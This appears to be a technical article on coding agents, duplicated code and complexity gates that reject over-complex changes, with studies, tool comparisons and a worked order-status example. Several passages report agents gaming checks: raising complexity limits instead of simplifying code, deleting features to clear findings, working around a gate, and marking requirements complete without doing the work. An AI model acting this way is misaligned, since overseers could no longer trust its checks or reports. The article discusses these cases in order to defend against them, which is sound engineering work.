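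The true number may be higher, because Juergens and colleagues counted a difference as harmless when developers were unsure, and developers rated only a sample of the differences in one system. But the researchers did not measure the fault rate in the rest of the code. They compared the fault rate in inconsistent clones with published rates for other software, which range from 0.1 to 50 faults per 1,000 lines, so the study can't show that duplicated code is worse than other code in the same system. It also ignored clones shorter than ten statements and would have missed both the access check and the tax formula.

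Copies seem less dangerous when programmers know about them. Of the five systems, the one with the lowest share of unintended differences was a 17-year-old Cobol program whose maintainers routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) examined three Java systems at one company and found faults in 17% of the inconsistent clones. Developers had changed most of these clones together and fixed half of the faults consistently. An agent that starts each task in a new session doesn't remember where the copies are, so it has to search for them every time.

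### Missed copies and tests that still pass

Agents vary widely in how well they handle changes in several places. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four agents 404 bugs whose fixes required edits in at least two places. The agents produced patches that passed all the tests for between 27% of the bugs (Qwen Code) and 93% (Claude Code). They succeeded less often when the necessary edits were more varied and more scattered.

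The researchers also recorded whether each patch changed every file that the developers' fix had changed. No agent changed all of those files for more than 75% of the bugs. Claude Code must therefore have passed all the tests on at least 17% of the bugs while leaving at least one of those files unchanged. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but others may have left a fault in code that the tests didn't cover.

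*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists such partial fixes as a type of failure. Its examples include updating the code for one file format but not another, and fixing one code path but leaving an equivalent one broken. In *WideSWE* (2026), which tests changes that span several repositories, an agent carried a requirement from a Python project to a Ruby one but didn't apply it to every relevant part of each project. These cases show that agents miss copies, but not how often this happens in everyday work.

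Tests often don't catch defects that the agent misses. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark built from 212 pairs of real pull requests. In each pair, the first pull request introduced a defect and the second repaired it, typically 88 days later. The benchmark gives an agent only the first task, then runs the tests for both.

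Across eleven models, agents solved the first task in 60.7% of attempts, but only 14.8% of attempts both solved it and avoided the later defect. About three-quarters of the successful solutions therefore failed the tests for that defect. When five of the models received a description of the defect, they fixed it 91.2% of the time on average, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

The benchmark includes only tasks where the original change had the defect, so the original developers would have scored zero, and the results don't show that agents are worse than people. Patel and colleagues also didn't record how many of the defects involved duplicated code. The benchmark is still good evidence for steps 4 and 5, because it shows that code can pass the tests for a task and contain a fault that someone has to fix months later.

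Out-of-date, or stale, tests add to the problem. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines whether agents can keep a project's tests current. Agents found stale tests the hardest kind to identify, but once found, these were easier to repair than missing tests. An agent that overlooks the invoice endpoint will probably overlook its tests too.

### Inherited faults and tangled code

Poor structure could also cause failures more gradually, by making each later change harder to get right. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* gives the most direct evidence on this question, and most of its evidence suggests that inherited faults, rather than poor structure, cause the later failures. Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' changes.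 But two-thirds of the codebases that agents had changed were already failing tests from earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents' success rate was 2.7 points higher on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one example from *ChainSWE* (2026), another benchmark of successive bug fixes, an agent wrote only a script to reproduce a bug and never changed the faulty file. Its fix for the next bug worked on a correct codebase but failed on the one that still contained the first bug.

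This weakens the claim that tangled code makes agents fail, but the test was short. Each sequence had only three tasks, whereas the god object in k10s took seven months to develop. The projects were also small, and half of them had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python. The result also doesn't rule out structure as a cause of the inherited faults. If an agent updates one copy of a duplicated access check and misses the other, the next agent inherits a broken feature, partly because of the duplication.

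### Defects in merged changes

Studies of real projects disagree about whether agents' changes contain more faults than people's. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged change within 30 days. They had a language model judge whether each candidate was a repair, and checked samples of its answers by hand. They found repairs for 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that made the original change also made about 70% of the repairs to agents' changes.

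Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a more favourable result. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in Python projects. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain a change that later led to a bug, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

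*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) measured how often projects reverted (undid) commits. They reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. The revert rate for OpenHands, another agent, was 34% higher than the human rate. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting the change.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies attribute faults to earlier changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had last changed them. In the access check example, the repair changes the condition in `download_invoice`, so this method would attribute the fault to whoever first wrote that line, not to the agent that failed to update it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a repair only if it edited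 a file that the original change had also edited. If the two endpoints are in separate files, their method would miss this fault as well. Both studies may therefore undercount the faults that duplication causes, for people as well as agents.

The tasks may differ too, since agents often get narrow, well-defined jobs. Neither study includes pull requests from after November 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models. At most, they suggest a modest difference in fault rates, and neither tests whether poor structure explains it.

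There is even less evidence about security. Liu and colleagues found that AI commits introduced more security warnings than they removed, while Mao and colleagues found almost the same rate of high-risk warnings in AI and human code. Both studies relied on automatic scanners, which usually can't tell who is supposed to see an invoice and so would be unlikely to report the missed access check.

### Surveys of failed releases

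DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who build software about how often their releases fail or need urgent rework, which it calls delivery instability. Its 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, found that AI adoption "is currently associated with increasing instability" (quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, 2025). DORA estimates that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability but will also report being more effective. AI use was also linked to faster delivery, whereas a year earlier it had been linked to slower delivery.

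DORA released its newest report, on the financial return from AI, in May 2026. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report. The number of failures also depends on how many changes a team makes, so a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 200 would go from 5 failures to 12.

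The post also cites DORA for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These figures are hard to reconcile because, if both described the same teams, those teams would be merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before, yet the post says their output rose. The figures may come from different data, so the 242% shouldn't be treated as a DORA finding without checking its origin.

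DORA's surveys cover releases and working practices but don't measure the structure of the code. The 2026 report's explanation also concerns practices. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report argues that AI magnifies existing problems in organisations that lack mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews.

Companies that sell tools for these problems also publish figures. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large US and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them said their organisation had had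 an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

The 81% doesn't show that AI made incidents more common. A large company releases many changes in six months, and if AI helped write much of its code, at least one incident will probably involve that code. The survey didn't compare its results with those of companies that don't use AI, or with incidents linked to human code.

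### The causes of recent outages

People have blamed AI-written code for several large outages in 2025 and 2026, but the reported causes give little support for this. Allen (2026), for example, in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, attributes the failures of November 2026 to companies that cut staff and relied on language models to write code.

On 13 November, the US aviation regulator stopped all departures for more than four hours. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials finally blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed on the same day. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft traced the failure to a bug in a fix it had released in July. The bug made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.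 The bug had gone unnoticed in live systems for over three months, so a long delay between a faulty change and its effects isn't unique to agents.

AI played a part in other outages that month by finding security flaws that organisations then rushed to repair, not by writing bad code. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a US senator's office linked outages at several banks and the National Security Agency to botched patches for these flaws. One security specialist told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Tangled code could make such patches riskier, because a repair in one place may break something elsewhere, but nobody has published evidence that this happened here.

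Earlier outages had other causes. In *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure*, Smith (2026) links five incidents at GitHub to the load from rapid growth in the use of its automation service and AI assistant. A large Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 began with a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish. Hall (2026) points out in *AI code quality* that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code.

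These reports show that a rise in outages during a period of AI adoption is poor evidence about the quality of AI-written code. They don't rule out that agent-written code contributed to some outages, since companies rarely publish who wrote a faulty line.

### Finding flaws and writing them

Recorded vulnerabilities have surged in 2026, but the surge alone doesn't show that agents write insecure code, because the count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. If a program has 100 flaws, and researchers find 10 of them one year and another 60 the next with the help of a new model, the yearly count rises sixfold even if nobody has written a new flaw.

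The 2026 surge seems to come mainly from the discovery of existing flaws. Bank of America, for example, hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, according to Forlini. Much of the code in large companies predates coding agents, so many of these flaws are probably old.

A yearly total of flaws can't show whether agents write more of them than people do. To find out, researchers would have to trace each flaw to the change that introduced it, identify whether a person or an agent wrote that change, and divide each group's flaws by the amount of code it wrote. They would also have to search both groups' code equally hard.

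### Changes that people don't have time to understand

Careful review could stop a fault between steps 4 and 5, but agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Suppose a team merges 20 changes a week and spends half an hour reviewing each. If agents double the number of changes, the team must either review for 20 hours a week instead of 10 or cut each review to 15 minutes. At Spotify, the number of merged changes per month more than doubled with AI, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company then revised how it tests, monitors and rolls back changes.

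Many teams seem to be reviewing less. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, though someone may have read the code without leaving a comment. The leaders in Undo's survey estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully understand it. Other pull requests are left waiting. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 fixes that projects had not accepted, and in 17.3% of cases the pull request had just been inactive for a long time.

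Review is also poorly suited to catching a missed copy. A reviewer normally sees only the lines that a change adds or removes, and the agent didn't touch the access check in `download_invoice`. The reviewer has to remember that the second endpoint exists, which is less likely if they wrote neither endpoint.

Asking agents to review their own work helps somewhat but often has drawbacks. Patel and colleagues had three models inspect and correct their own finished patches.

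| Model | Original task solved, before and after self-review | Task solved and later defect avoided, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% → 69.8% | 18.4% → 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% → 68.4% | 24.5% → 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% → 57.1% | 17.0% → 18.4% |

All three models avoided more of the later defects but broke some working solutions. A prompt to consider unstated edge cases from the start worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that prompt, the model both solved the task and avoided the defect 31.6% of the time, and it did only slightly worse on the original task. The same prompt made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

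The amount of code reviewed at once also matters. In *Active-SWE* (2026), an agent found almost none of a repository's recorded bugs when it had to review all the code together, but did much better when it worked through the whole repository about two files at a time. A review in small batches could still miss the faulty access check, because each endpoint looks reasonable on its own and the two may never be in the same batch.

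## How a complexity gate checks an agent's change

Reviewers who see only the changed lines can't easily tell that a function has been growing for months. A complexity gate automatically measures the whole function every time it changes and rejects the change if the scores break a set limit. This catches tangled functions while the agent that wrote them can still fix them easily. The gate can't detect the outdated access check in `download_invoice`, because neither endpoint is complex.

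### The algorithm

```text
revisions = 0
repeat:
    problems = build errors and failing tests
    if there are none:
        for each function in the changed files:
            old = the matching function before the change, if any
            for each metric:
                score = metric(function)
                if score > limit and (no old or score > metric(old)):
                    add to problems
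                else if old exists and score - metric(old) > allowed rise:
                    add to problems
    if problems is empty: accept the change and stop
    if revisions = 3: pass the change to a person and stop
    send the problems to the agent, which revises the code
    revisions = revisions + 1
```

To calculate the scores, the gate parses each changed file into a tree of functions, loops and conditions. It does this for the code before and after the agent's change.

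The simplest way to match functions is by file and name, but this fails when the agent renames either. If `update_order` became `process_event`, the gate would treat it as a new function. A function that was already over the limit would then fail even though it had not become more complex, and an agent could get around the rule on complexity increases by renaming a function as it grew. Git, which most projects use to track versions, treats a file as renamed if the old and new versions are at least 50% similar, and a gate can apply a similar test to the bodies of functions.

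The build and the tests come first because a simpler function is no use if it no longer works. *LLMLOOP* (2026), a system for improving generated code, also compiles the code and then runs the tests before static analysis, with a limit on the number of attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes a stricter design that keeps a revision only if all the tests pass and its score is no worse than before.

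An agent can also clear a finding by deleting the feature that caused it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, had agents repair pull requests that broke project rules, using findings from a checker that Wynter's company sells. Claude Sonnet 5.5 removed part of the new feature in 29 of 125 runs, but in only 2 when the checker also reported deleted files. In 21 Python repairs, agents kept the file but removed the new behaviour from it, which a check for missing files can't detect. A gate that matches functions already identifies the ones that have disappeared, so it can report those too.

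0xPolygon's *Diffguard* is designed for agents to rerun until every check passes. Limiting the number of attempts seems safer, because some functions are complicated for good reasons, and an agent that can't satisfy the gate may keep rearranging code that was fine. The limit of three in the pseudocode is arbitrary.

### One change through the gate

Suppose the shop program records an order's progress in true/false flags. It calls `update_order` whenever the payment company or the courier reports an event.

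```python
def update_order(order, event):
    if event == "paid":
        order.paid = True
        send_receipt(order)
    if event == "shipped":
        order.shipped = True
        send_tracking(order)
```

Someone asks an agent to handle returned parcels. The shop should refund each paid order once, but keep the delivery charge if the customer chose express delivery. The agent adds a third flag, `returned`, and nests the new code under it.

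```python
def update_order(order, event):
    if event == "paid":
        order.paid = True
        send_receipt(order)
    if event == "shipped":
        order.shipped = True
        send_tracking(order)
    if event == "returned":
        if order.shipped:
            if not order.returned:
                order.returned = True
                order.returned_on = today()
                restock(order)
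                if order.paid:
                    order.refund = order.total
                    if order.express:
                        order.refund -= order.delivery
                    send_refund(order)
```

The tests pass, so the gate calculates the scores.

| Metric | Before | After | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 8 | at most 10 | pass |
| Cognitive complexity | 2 | 17 | at most 15 | fail |
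| ABC size | 3.5 | 10.5 | may rise by 5 | fail |

Seven `if` statements give a cyclomatic complexity of 8. The three outer `if` statements each add 1 point to cognitive complexity, and the four nested ones add 2, 3, 4 and 5. ABC size triples because the function now has six assignments, five calls and seven conditions, up from two of each.

The gate sends the agent this message:

```text
orders.py, update_order
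  Cognitive complexity: 2 -> 17 (limit 15)
  ABC size: 3.5 -> 10.5 (may rise by 5)
    assignments 2 -> 6, calls 2 -> 5, conditions 2 -> 7
Reduce the nesting. If the conditions test several true/false
fields of one object, consider one status with named values.
Keep the current behaviour and rerun the tests. Do not split
the function into helpers that only make sense together.
```

The agent replaces the flags with four named states. One table lists which event moves an order from one state to the next, and another lists what the shop does when an order enters each state.

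```python
class Status(Enum):
    PLACED = "placed"
    PAID = "paid"
    SHIPPED = "shipped"
    RETURNED = "returned"

def accept_return(order):
    order.returned_on = today()
    restock(order)
    order.refund = order.total
    if order.express:
        order.refund -= order.delivery
    send_refund(order)

NEXT_STATUS = {
    (Status.PLACED, "paid"): Status.PAID,
    (Status.PAID, "shipped"): Status.SHIPPED,
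    (Status.SHIPPED, "returned"): Status.RETURNED,
}

ACTIONS = {
    Status.PAID: send_receipt,
    Status.SHIPPED: send_tracking,
    Status.RETURNED: accept_return,
}

def update_order(order, event):
    status = NEXT_STATUS.get((order.status, event))
    if status is None:
        return
    order.status = status
    ACTIONS[status](order)
```

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | ABC size |
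|---|---|---|---|
| `update_order` | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| `accept_return` | 2 | 1 | 4.4 |

The gate accepts this version. Part of the drop comes from moving decisions into tables that these metrics don't score, as with the month-name lookup. But the code is also simpler, because it has only four states, while the three flags allowed eight combinations. `accept_return` doesn't need to check whether the order was paid, shipped or already returned, because the program calls it only when a shipped order comes back.

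However, the revision changes what the program does in cases that the tests may not cover. The version with flags records a parcel as shipped even if nobody has paid for it. The new version ignores a "shipped" event for an unpaid order, so if some business customers pay by invoice after delivery, the shop will lose track of their parcels. No complexity score would show this, so someone who knows how the shop works has to notice it or write a test for it.

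### What to put in the message

A score alone doesn't show an agent what to change. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) added a report to the agent's context after every turn that changed code. The report briefly explained cyclomatic complexity, then listed each changed function above a limit of 6, with its file, line number and score. It also gave general advice, such as using early returns instead of nested conditions and moving separate responsibilities into clearly named functions. It warned against one-line wrappers and meaningless helpers, because splitting a function can lower its score without making the code simpler.

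*adit-code*, a tool that measures how hard files are for agents to work with, pairs each metric with a repair. It suggests extracting the inner logic for deep nesting and grouping parameters in an object when there are too many. According to its documentation, file length best predicted how many tool calls an agent needed across 49 repositories (median correlation 0.47, compared with 0.34 for nesting). The other metrics are still useful because they point to a particular repair, while a line count shows only that a file is long.

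The checker's message should list every place that needs work. One pull request in Wynter's study added a required argument to a function but left four calls without it. The checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call, although without the checker it had fixed the whole problem every time. Larger models did not make this mistake, and the checker now reports all four calls.

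*cleat*, a set of gates for agent-written code, never includes the command for accepting new debt in its failure messages, because an agent that has just failed a check might simply run it.

### Fixed limits, rises and ratchets

A fixed limit is easy to explain, but a function can become much more complex before reaching it. The documentation for *metron*, another open-source gate, gives an example from Cobra, a Go library for building command-line programs. One change raised a function's cognitive complexity from 3 to 12, still under the default limit of 15. *metron* flagged it because its default settings don't allow an existing function's score to rise at all.

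If the gate allows no rise in complexity, adding a single `if` to a short function would fail the check, and the agent might respond with a helper function that makes the code harder to follow. A small allowance avoids this, but an agent can use it up again in every change, so a function could gain 5 points a week and still pass. The pseudocode therefore sets a fixed limit as well as an allowed rise.

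Old codebases may have hundreds of functions above any sensible limit. If the gate rejected every change to them, it would block ordinary work and the team would probably switch it off. A ratchet solves this by accepting existing scores but rejecting changes that make them worse. *crapkit*, a gate that combines complexity with test coverage, stores the current score of every function above its limit in a file. When a later change improves one of these functions and passes the full check, the tool lowers the stored score so the function can't return to its old level.

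The gate in *You can't review your way out of a god object* instead recalculates its baseline from the latest commit. If an object has six fields, the gate blocks a change that adds a seventh. The article also describes five projects where the number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 12 was frozen, at 62, 18, 9, about 8 and 1. A ratchet on a count lets a function that already scores 13 grow to 30, because the count stays the same. Storing a score for each function avoids this.

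The baseline also needs protection. If a check rejects a function and someone then measures the code again and uses that measurement as the new baseline, the function no longer counts as changed and the next check passes. *crapkit* prevents this by ignoring any measurement made after a failed check until a later check passes, unless someone deliberately selects it. *OPAL* (2026), which has agents improve libraries of computer-checked mathematical proofs, assumes that the agent may have altered anything in its working directory, so it takes the baseline from a separate trusted copy and rebuilds the agent's version from source.

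### Separate limits or one combined score

A combined score can hide the fact that one measure is over its limit. In the first version of the returns feature, `update_order` scored 8 for cyclomatic complexity, 17 for cognitive complexity and 10.5 for ABC size. Dividing these by limits of 10, 15 and 17 gives 0.80, 1.13 and 0.62. The average is 0.85, which is below 1, so the function would pass even though its cognitive complexity is too high. Like the Maintainability Index, the average also doesn't show what to improve. Both *metron* and *adit-code* avoid composite scores, partly for this reason.

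Separate limits have drawbacks too. *slop*, a linter for codebases that agents mostly write, has more than ten, including 10 for cyclomatic complexity, 15 for cognitive complexity and 400 for the number of paths through a function that don't repeat a loop. Many of them overlap. In its sample report, both functions that break the cognitive limit also break the cyclomatic one, so the cognitive limit flags no additional functions. Each additional limit also gives the agent another chance to make a pointless change. A team could start with two or three metrics that measure different things, such as nesting and assignments, and add others only when they catch problems that the first ones miss.

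Improving one metric sometimes makes another slightly worse. *OPAL* measures six metrics separately and allows a small loss on the others if the main one improves. It records such a change as a trade-off instead of a clean pass, so a person can find it later.

### What three real tools calculate

abcop calculates ABC size in 17 programming languages. Its default limits are 17 for a function and 120 for a module. Its messages include the three counts. In one example, a function has 7 assignments, 14 calls and 9 conditions, for a size of 18.06, so the agent can see that calls contribute most. When it checks a change to a large old module, it adds up only the functions that the change touched, so a small fix doesn't fail because of the rest of the file. But it compares scores only with fixed limits. An agent that reduced an old function's size from 40 to 30 would still get an error.

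*metron* combines a cognitive complexity check with two other kinds of check. One is mutation testing, which puts small deliberate errors in the code and reruns the tests to see whether they fail. *metron*'s documentation shows a discount function whose tests run every line but miss 12 of 15 such errors. For example, the tests still pass if the discount for gold customers falls from 20% to 10%. The other check compares the change with a graph of which functions call which across the repository. It can report code that nothing calls, or a call that bypasses a function everything else goes through. An early version also reported connections that existed before the change, so adding comments to six functions produced five false findings. The check now reports only new connections.

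*crapkit* uses the CRAP score, short for Change Risk Anti-Patterns, which comes from a 2007 tool called crap4j:

CRAP = CC² × (1 − coverage)³ + CC

CC is cyclomatic complexity, and coverage is the share of the function's branches that the tests run. A function with a CC of 12 scores 144 + 12 = 156 with no coverage, 18 + 12 = 30 with half coverage, and 12 with full coverage. The idea is that complicated code is less risky if tests would catch a mistake in it.

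The usual limit for crap4j is 30, which permits an untested function with a complexity of 5 and a fully tested one with a complexity of 30. *crapkit* sets its default limit at 6. The score can never be lower than the complexity, so a function with a complexity of 7 fails however well the team tests it. Less complex functions need less test coverage to pass. A function with a complexity of 5 needs about 66% coverage, while one with a complexity of 2 scores exactly 6 with no tests and passes.

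The score is limited because coverage shows whether tests ran a line, not whether they checked its result. The dashboard in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* had a file with 100% statement coverage but no unit tests of its own. One large test of the whole application ran every statement in the file, yet the tests missed 13 deliberate errors there. *metron* avoids this problem by replacing coverage in the CRAP formula with the share of deliberate errors that the tests catch. This measures the tests better but takes longer, because the suite has to run again for each error.

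With their default complexity limits, the three tools would give different results for the first version of the returns feature. abcop would accept it because its ABC size is under 17. crapkit would reject it for its cyclomatic complexity of 8, and metron would reject it for both its cognitive complexity of 17 and the rise of 15. All three would accept the version with named states. The default limits come from convention and the judgement of the tools' developers, not from experiments that show where code becomes hard to change.

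### Where the check runs

A check that runs while the agent works gives the quickest feedback, because the agent still has the relevant code in its context. Chapados and colleagues measured complexity after every turn that changed a file. Measuring complexity takes little time at this stage because only the changed files need parsing, but measuring coverage can be slow because the tests have to run again. On SlopCodeBench, rerunning the agent's tests typically added 33% to 44% to the time the model took.

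*crapkit* can report a function right after the agent edits it, but it can't block the edit, which is already saved. A second check runs when someone tries to commit the code and can refuse the commit. It uses only complexity, because the tests haven't yet run on the new version. The full check, before merging, adds coverage, the ratchet and any newly failing tests. *cleat* also runs when the agent tries to finish, and gives the agent any failure as its next task.

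Whoever controls a computer, possibly including the agent, can remove the checks that run on it. The check before merging is harder to avoid if it runs on a server and changes can't be merged without it. *cleat* recommends giving the agent its own account on the code-hosting service, without permission to approve changes or bypass the rules, because an agent that uses its programmer's account could approve its own work.

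### A trial of lint messages

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes how a dashboard's programmer tried this kind of feedback on a real project. The agents had almost no written guidance on code quality, to make the effect of the checks easier to see. While they worked, they got feedback from a type checker, ESLint, a security scanner, dependency rules and the test suite. The same checks ran again on a server after each change was integrated. Slower reviews, such as those of security and modularity, ran repeatedly to find problems that build up over time.

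The programmer replaced some of ESLint's standard messages with advice. In the message about `any`, the programmer wrote that important concepts should have types but that unnecessary types clutter the code, and left the decision to the agent. If the agent kept `any`, it had to switch off the warning for that line and give a reason. The programmer also let the agent raise limits on size and complexity slightly when refactoring was unnecessary or impossible. The rule would then apply again if the code got worse.

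The agent often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity instead of simplifying the function. It treated no other limit this way. When the programmer pushed it, it suggested good refactorings, so it was capable of simplifying the code. The programmer later discovered that the complexity rule had no custom message, so the agent hadn't been told that raising the limit should be a rare exception. This suggests that the wording of a message matters a great deal, though the programmer doesn't report whether adding the missing advice solved the problem.

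The limits on file and function length led to a lot of useful refactoring, but they also led the agent to split the frontend's components into smaller and smaller ones. The frontend uses React, a library in which programmers build a page from nested components. The agent passed the same values down a growing chain of components, and many ended up with long lists of properties. In the shop program, an order page might pass the currency, the customer and the refund settings to a table, which passes them to a row, which passes them to a button. Each component would be short and have a low complexity score, but adding one more setting would mean editing all four.

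A limit on the number of properties might catch this, but it could also move the complexity somewhere else. The programmer suspected that there were more such conflicts between rules, and worried that too much feedback would lead an agent to over-engineer its refactoring. The trial was one person's project and had no comparison version, so we can't tell from it how often either problem occurs.

### Exceptions and changes to the limits

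Some functions, such as the month-name switch, should be allowed to break a limit. A gate without such exceptions encourages people and agents to get around it. *IACDM* (2026) reports that, in a test of its own development process, a gate couldn't read the test output and so blocked four projects whose tests had all passed. The agents found workarounds, which the paper calls a rational response to a gate that offered no legitimate way forward.

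A useful record of an exception gives the function, the metric, the score allowed, the reason and the person who approved it. The exception should cover as little code as possible. When *CodeCureAgent* (2025), an agent that repairs static-analysis warnings, classifies a warning as false, it tries to silence one line rather than a whole class, because a class-wide exception could hide warnings about code added later. The equivalent for a complexity limit is to let one function keep its current score but not exceed it.

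Exceptions also need to stay visible. The gate in *You can't review your way out of a god object* accepts a comment giving a reason, but still lists the function in its reports. To override *crapkit* at commit, a person has to give a reason. The tool then sends an alert, adds the function to the ratchet file and writes a log entry, and it refuses the override if any of these steps fails. The dashboard's programmer found that the agent's exceptions were a good place to start a code review.

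If the agent can change the gate's limits, it can pass without simplifying its code. Raising a limit from 10 to 15 takes one edit, while simplifying a function may take many and can break tests. An agent trying to finish a task therefore has a reason to raise the limit, as the agent in the dashboard trial often did. *metron*'s instructions forbid agents to edit its limits, delete tests or switch off warnings to get a pass. An agent can ignore instructions, so *cleat* also blocks its edits to the settings and stored scores, and can set up the repository so that a named person has to approve any change to them.

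The same applies to checks that depend on the agent's own report. In an early version of the process in *IACDM*, the agent marked each requirement as complete and the gate checked only the marks, so the agent could pass without doing the work.

People who want the agent to succeed may also be tempted to relax the limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that someone who isn't responsible for releasing the agent should approve any change to a limit. It also recommends regularly checking whether the score still tracks an independent measure of quality, especially after a change of model. For a complexity gate, a team could have programmers rate a sample of accepted changes without seeing the scores. If the scores improve while the ratings stay the same or fall, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the metric without making the code easier to change.

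### Clones, types and dependency rules

Complexity scores don't detect duplicated code, so a team also needs a clone detector, which compares the change with the rest of the project. *crapkit* compares functions of at least eight lines and reports pairs that share about 80% of their content. *cleat* rejects a change that copies an existing block or raises the project's share of duplicated lines. Both would probably miss the two postcode functions.

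Strict types can catch errors that a complexity gate misses or causes. When the agent replaces `paid`, `shipped` and `returned` with a single status, other parts of the shop program may still read the old flags. If the agent removes the flags from the order's type, a type checker can list every place that still uses them, except where the code uses `any` or turns off checking for a line. *cleat* therefore keeps a list of the existing places where code turns off a check, and rejects any new ones.

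Dependency rules control which parts of a program may use which others. The dashboard's programmer added them about halfway through the project, when the folder structure had already become somewhat haphazard. With an agent's help, the programmer divided the server code into layers. Routes receive requests and call services. Services fetch data through clients, which connect to outside systems. The services then pass the data to domain code, which does the calculations. The tool dependency-cruiser then checked the imports. If a client imported a service, for example, the tool reported an error that described the whole layer structure again.

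The rules helped the agent clean up the existing folders. Afterwards it broke them a few times and corrected itself after reading the error messages. It also created new folders outside the layers, where none of the rules applied, so the programmer added a rule that every new file must be in one of the planned folders. Writing such rules used to take a lot of time because the tool's configuration is hard to learn, but the agent did most of that work. The programmer found the rules a useful replacement for a written description of the code's structure.

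The rules can check only imports, file names and folders, so they missed the misplaced fallback to mock data.

Teams also have to write most rules of this kind themselves. Wynter planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of them broke project-specific rules, such as a ban on importing web code into the data layer. Nine free static-analysis tools with their standard settings together found only 8 of the 31.

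## Whether pushing back improves the code

Rejecting an agent's change is worthwhile only if the next version is easier to maintain. In two controlled trials from 2026, feedback on complexity lowered complexity scores, but neither trial showed that it made later changes easier.

### The Wily trial

Wily is a tool that measures how a change affects a codebase's complexity. *Wily* (Shaw and Beheshti, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with and without the tool. Without it, the agent learned only whether its patch passed the tests. With it, the agent also got a report after each patch on how the complexity had changed, and could then revise the patch.

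The reports reduced the average growth in complexity by 10% to 27% and the growth in logical lines (roughly, statements) by 8% to 23%. The share of tasks solved fell by less than 1.3 percentage points, or at most six of the 500.

These percentages describe only what the patches added, not the whole codebase. With a 27% reduction, a patch that would have added 10 points of complexity adds 7.3. Both models' patches remained substantially more complex than the human ones. Since lines fell almost as much as complexity, the agents may mostly have written less code rather than structured it better.

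Wily calculates cyclomatic complexity, the Maintainability Index and logical lines, so the trial doesn't test feedback on state. No published trial seems to have given agents feedback on ABC size or data dependencies and measured how maintainable the code became. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) fed complexity scores back to models whose code had failed its tests and asked them to change the five that mattered most, but this was meant to help the code pass rather than make it easier to maintain.

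### Measurements compared with advice alone

Wily's control group got only test results, so the complexity report may have helped only by reminding agents to keep the code simple. Chapados and colleagues tested this by giving one group of agents the full complexity reports and another group only the general advice from those reports, without any measurements. Four models worked on 35 SlopCodeBench problems, 25 Python libraries to rebuild from specifications, and 35 updates to existing projects.

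On SlopCodeBench, the advice lowered erosion in Claude Haiku 5.5's code by 0.38, and the measurements lowered it by only another 0.05. For the other three models, the advice lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.20, and the measurements removed nearly all of the remaining erosion.

| Model | Erosion with advice only | Change with measurements | Change after undoing splits | Change in total branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
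| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 | −16% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.08 | −16% |
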